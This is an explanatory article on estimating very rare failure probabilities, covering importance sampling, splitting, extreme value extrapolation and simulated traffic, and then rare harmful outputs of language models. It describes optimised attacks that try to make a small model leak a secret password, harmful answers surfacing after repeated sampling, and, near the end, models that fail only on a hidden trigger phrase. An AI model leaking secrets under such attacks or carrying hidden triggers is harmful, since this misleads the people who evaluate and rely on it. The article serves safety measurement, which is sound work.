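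People also choose tasks according to what they think an agent can do. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would make the measured success rate rise more slowly than the agents' ability. A company that wants to know whether a new agent is more reliable should therefore compare agents on a fixed set of tasks, and separately record which tasks its staff assign.

These figures count tasks completed without human help, so they don't measure how much damage the other tasks caused. An agent that stops to ask for advice and one that deletes the wrong files both count as not completing the task alone. To use such figures in a safety analysis, the company would need a separate rate for each failure mode within each type of task.

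## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

An agent that deletes the wrong files once in a million tasks will probably pass every test its developers can practically run. Even a fast simulation is too slow if it draws its inputs at random. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) explains that the number of runs needed for a given relative precision grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure probability. Estimating a probability of 1 in a million to within about 20% takes roughly 100 million runs.

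Engineers therefore use methods that get more information from each run. They can deliberately make failures common, then correct the estimated failure rate to account for this. They can also measure how close a component comes to failing and use the near-failures to estimate how often it will fail.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous inputs more often than they occur in reality, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the real chance of input x and Q(x) is its chance in the test, the estimate from n runs is

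P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × sum over the runs of w(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

As before, w(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. An input that appears 500 times too often counts 1/500 as much.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has trouble with low sun on a wet road, conditions that occur in 1 in 1,000 scenes (the figures in this example are invented). Its developers simulate 2,000 scenes, half of them with these conditions.

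| Scene | Real share | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 10 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 100,000. Random sampling would take about a million runs, 500 times as many, to produce ten failures.

### A confident estimate that is far too low

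Suppose the detector also misses half of all pedestrians carrying a large mirror, who appear in 1 of 10,000 scenes. Nobody has thought of mirrors, so these scenes are among "everything else". They add 5 in 100,000 to the failure probability, bringing the true total to 6 in 100,000.

The 1,000 other scenes have only about a 5% chance of including such a miss. In the remaining 95% of tests, the developers get an estimate near 1 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value. The usual 95% interval for ten failures runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 100,000, which excludes the true value. If a mirror failure turns up, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is 17 times too high. The average over many repetitions of the test would be correct, but a team that runs it once gets an estimate that is either far too low or far too high.

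*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this result for a system with two failure regions. When the sampling concentrates on one region, the estimate can be far too low even though the measured error looks small. Many programs adjust their sampling after each round towards the failures they have found. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimates from such programs become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions.

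Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed a more cautious method in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They train a neural network to draw a boundary that must enclose every failure but may also enclose some safe inputs. The probability that an input falls inside the boundary is then an upper limit on the failure probability. The guarantee requires, roughly, that making an input more extreme never turns a failure back into a success. Perception systems can easily break this condition. For example, light fog could hide an obstacle from a driverless train, while dense fog would trigger the train's weather check and make it stop.

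### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting estimates a rare event as a chain of more common ones. Suppose developers simulate 1,000 car trips and record how close each came to a collision. If 100 trips came within 3 metres of something, the chance of getting that close is about 1 in 10. The developers then make ten copies of each of these trips, restart them from the moment the car crossed the 3-metre mark, and let new random events determine what happens next. If 100 of the 1,000 copies come within 2 metres, that step also has a probability of about 1 in 10. They repeat this until some copies collide:

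P(collision) = P(within 3 m) × P(within 2 m, given within 3 m) × … × P(collision, given the last distance)

Six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a collision probability of 1 in a million from 6,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and random sampling would need about 18 million trips to achieve the same error. The real error is larger because copies of the same trip are identical up to the point where they were copied.

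The method needs a score that rises as a failure approaches. Physical closeness works for many collisions, but not when a hidden pedestrian steps out directly in front of the car. A detector's confidence can also be a poor score. If the detector labels a pedestrian a statue with high confidence, the program may have no series of increasingly uncertain outputs to follow.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

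Extreme value methods fit a curve to the worst results in a test and extend it to results nobody has seen. They rely on the theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three standard forms. Choosing the right form from limited data is difficult.

Suppose a network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway is wrong by more than 3 metres in 1 of 100 landings and by more than 4 metres in 1 of 1,000. At least two common curves pass through both points:

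| Error | If each extra metre divides the probability by the same number | If each doubling of the error does |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 m | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Over 4 m | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Over 6 m | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Over 10 m | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.5 million |

The curves differ by a factor of 4 at 6 metres and by about 650 at 10 metres. If the software rejects every estimate that jumps by more than 5 metres, the curves may not apply beyond that point. Extrapolating a short distance is therefore much safer than extrapolating to an aviation target.

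### Testing a self-driving car in simulated traffic

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to whole vehicles in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They build simulated traffic from recordings of real driving, then make dangerous manoeuvres by other cars more common. According to an earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the simulator alters only one nearby car at a time, mixing that car's natural behaviour with behaviour that is more likely to cause a crash.

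The speed-up can be large. Suppose human drivers cut in dangerously at 1 in a million opportunities, and the simulator raises this to 1 in 100. Crashes that follow a single dangerous cut-in then appear 10,000 times as often, so each counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. A hundred such crashes would give an estimate of their rate with a sampling error of about 20%.

That 20% doesn't include errors in the simulation itself. The 2025 version reports that its simulated traffic had realistic crash rates and crash types, which supports the model of human drivers. But Liu and colleagues define behavioural safety for a car whose sensors and software work properly. In their example, the car correctly detects another vehicle cutting in, and the test shows whether it responds well, so the resulting crash rate doesn't cover a detector that misses the other vehicle.

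Testing mainly in dangerous traffic could also miss failures in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so they add a separate test of basic driving skills in both normal and dangerous situations.

### Failures in only the simulator or only the world

A failure rate estimated in a simulator might be too high because flickering in the simulated grass makes the network fail, or too low because the simulator leaves out rubber marks that make the network fail on a real airport runway.

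*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways in simulated camera images. A statistical model predicted where failures were likely, and its predictions determined which conditions to simulate next. Importance sampling was then used to estimate the failure probability. Developers could check the simulator by flying a representative selection of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the network's outputs on real and simulated images.

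Such flights can reveal a bad simulator but can't confirm a very small failure probability. Suppose the simulation gives a probability of 1 in a million, and 300 real approaches reveal no failure that the simulator didn't predict. By the rule of three, failures the simulator misses could still occur in up to 1 in 100 real approaches, 10,000 times the simulated figure. Leaving out unsafe approaches makes the small probability even harder to confirm, because some failures may occur only in those.

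### Language model outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt to estimate such small probabilities. Wu and Hilton gave three small language models random sequences of tokens (words and word fragments) and tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

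The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token. An alternative, "activation extrapolation", used the numbers the model computes internally on ordinary inputs. Its best version split each set of internal numbers into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real cases into about 4 billion artificial ones. This recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent.

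Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than random sampling. But searching for inputs that produce the rare output can't always work. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

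Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a company wouldn't know. They did this partly because many of the estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) didn't make this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. They also tried splitting, which moves step by step through the model's internal numbers towards the chosen token.

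Splitting had less overall bias than activation extrapolation, which tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Extrapolation still gave some estimates far too low, because it assumed the wrong tail shape for the distribution of the model's activations. Which method scored better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

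### One question, thousands of answers

Because chatbots answer partly at random, a harmful answer may appear only after thousands of safe ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

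To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal numbers. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by how much less likely the original was to produce it. The estimates generally matched those from random sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes would affect the estimates.

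Small changes in a question's wording affected the estimated chance of failure far more than sampling error did. For one question, the model Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was less than 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then used the copy for importance sampling. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, using two models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In the easiest setting to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the retraining.

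The errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That accuracy may be enough to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to show that a model narrowly meets a limit.

Long answers make the weights unstable. If the copy makes each of 100 tokens slightly less likely, so that each contributes a factor of 1.1, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. One such answer can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues monitor this during retraining with the effective sample size:

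effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 127 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 5, so the 128 samples are worth only about as much as five equally weighted ones. A low value indicates unstable weights among the samples drawn, but the measure can't detect a kind of failure that the copy never produces. In the pedestrian example, all ten observed failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 10, the maximum, even though the test missed the mirrors.

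### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A company may also want to know how bad the worst of its users' questions will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each question in a small test, they measure the probability p that the model responds in a certain harmful way, even if it never does so during the test. They convert p into a score:

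score = −ln(−ln p)

They then plot the logarithm of the share of questions with at least a given score against that score, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides the exponent of the highest probability by the same number. Here is an invented example that uses two points instead of ten:

| Questions | Highest probability expected | Source |
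|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (1 in 460) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1 in 60) | Forecast |

For their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

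For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, a calculation that takes a single run of the model. A model could give the same information in many other sentences. The researchers also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. A service that receives billions of questions requires extrapolating much further.

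Angell and colleagues used their estimates for all harmful answers instead of the fixed sentence, and again found that a small set of questions could predict the risk in a larger one. But they randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions between the two sets, so nearly every question in the larger set had a rewording in the smaller one. This made the forecast easier than it would be for new questions.

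### Training a model to fail predictably

Forecasts from a straight line can be badly wrong if the deployment includes a type of failure that the test doesn't. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, May 2026) shows that the method of Jones and colleagues tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer direction. But if all the test scores come from common, fairly safe questions, the line describes only those questions. A rare, dangerous kind of question that appears after release can score far above it.

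In a game that reproduces this situation, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts will usually contain at least one.

To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model as well as the forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the forecast error. Without a safeguard, this training can make the model more dangerous while making it more predictable. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that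 would raise a prompt's risk score.

On passwords not used in training, this method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to keep the password secret, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. There, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to do the task well reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction to the forecasts raised the factor to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

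Schwarzer and Niekum also checked that training hadn't just made the password model leak the password later in its reply, where the risk score wouldn't count it. In 8,064 longer replies from a larger model, the original version leaked the password 388 times and the trained version never did. The trained models' forecasts also improved under five forecasting methods not used in training.

The main limitation is that training needs examples of the rare type. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new grids, but only with kinds of attack and trap found in the training data. They used the method on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The problem it addresses also occurs outside artificial games. When they applied the original forecast to toxic prompts from real conversations, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they evaluated, the largest of which had 32 billion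 parameters.

### Checking the assumptions before release

All these methods assume that what developers can observe in a test is informative about the failures they can't observe. Each method makes this assumption in a different form, so each needs a different check.

| Method | Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The test reaches every region that contributes many failures | Compare the estimate with a larger batch of random runs |
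| Splitting | The score rises before every important kind of failure | See whether known failures had high scores beforehand |
| Extreme value forecast | The curve that fits the worst observed cases continues | Forecast a larger test whose results are already known |
| Any simulation | The component fails on the same inputs in the real world | Repeat a sample of the runs in the real world |

For the pedestrian detector, 100,000 random scenes would contain about one failure if the estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right, but about six if the true rate were 6 in 100,000. If the estimate were right, six or more failures would occur in only about one in 1,700 such tests, so that many would be strong evidence of a missed region. This check takes 50 times as many runs as the original test, but only a tenth of the million that random sampling needed to find ten failures at the estimated rate.

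Developers can check a forecast by using 100 questions to predict the results for 10,000, and by fitting the line to the 5, 10 and 20 highest scores to see whether the forecast changes. Passing these checks supports a forecast for 10,000 questions more than one for a billion, because a type of question that makes up 1 in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the 10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sources of questions that look almost identical by standard statistical measures can differ by any amount in their worst cases.

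Failures without warning signs are the hardest to check for. A model might behave normally until it receives one particular phrase, and its answers to other phrases could give no hint of the failure. Developers can plant such a failure in a copy of the model, with a known probability of, say, 1 in 10 million, and ask a separate team to estimate that probability. If the team's method returns zero, the developers shouldn't rely on it to rule out similar failures in the original model.
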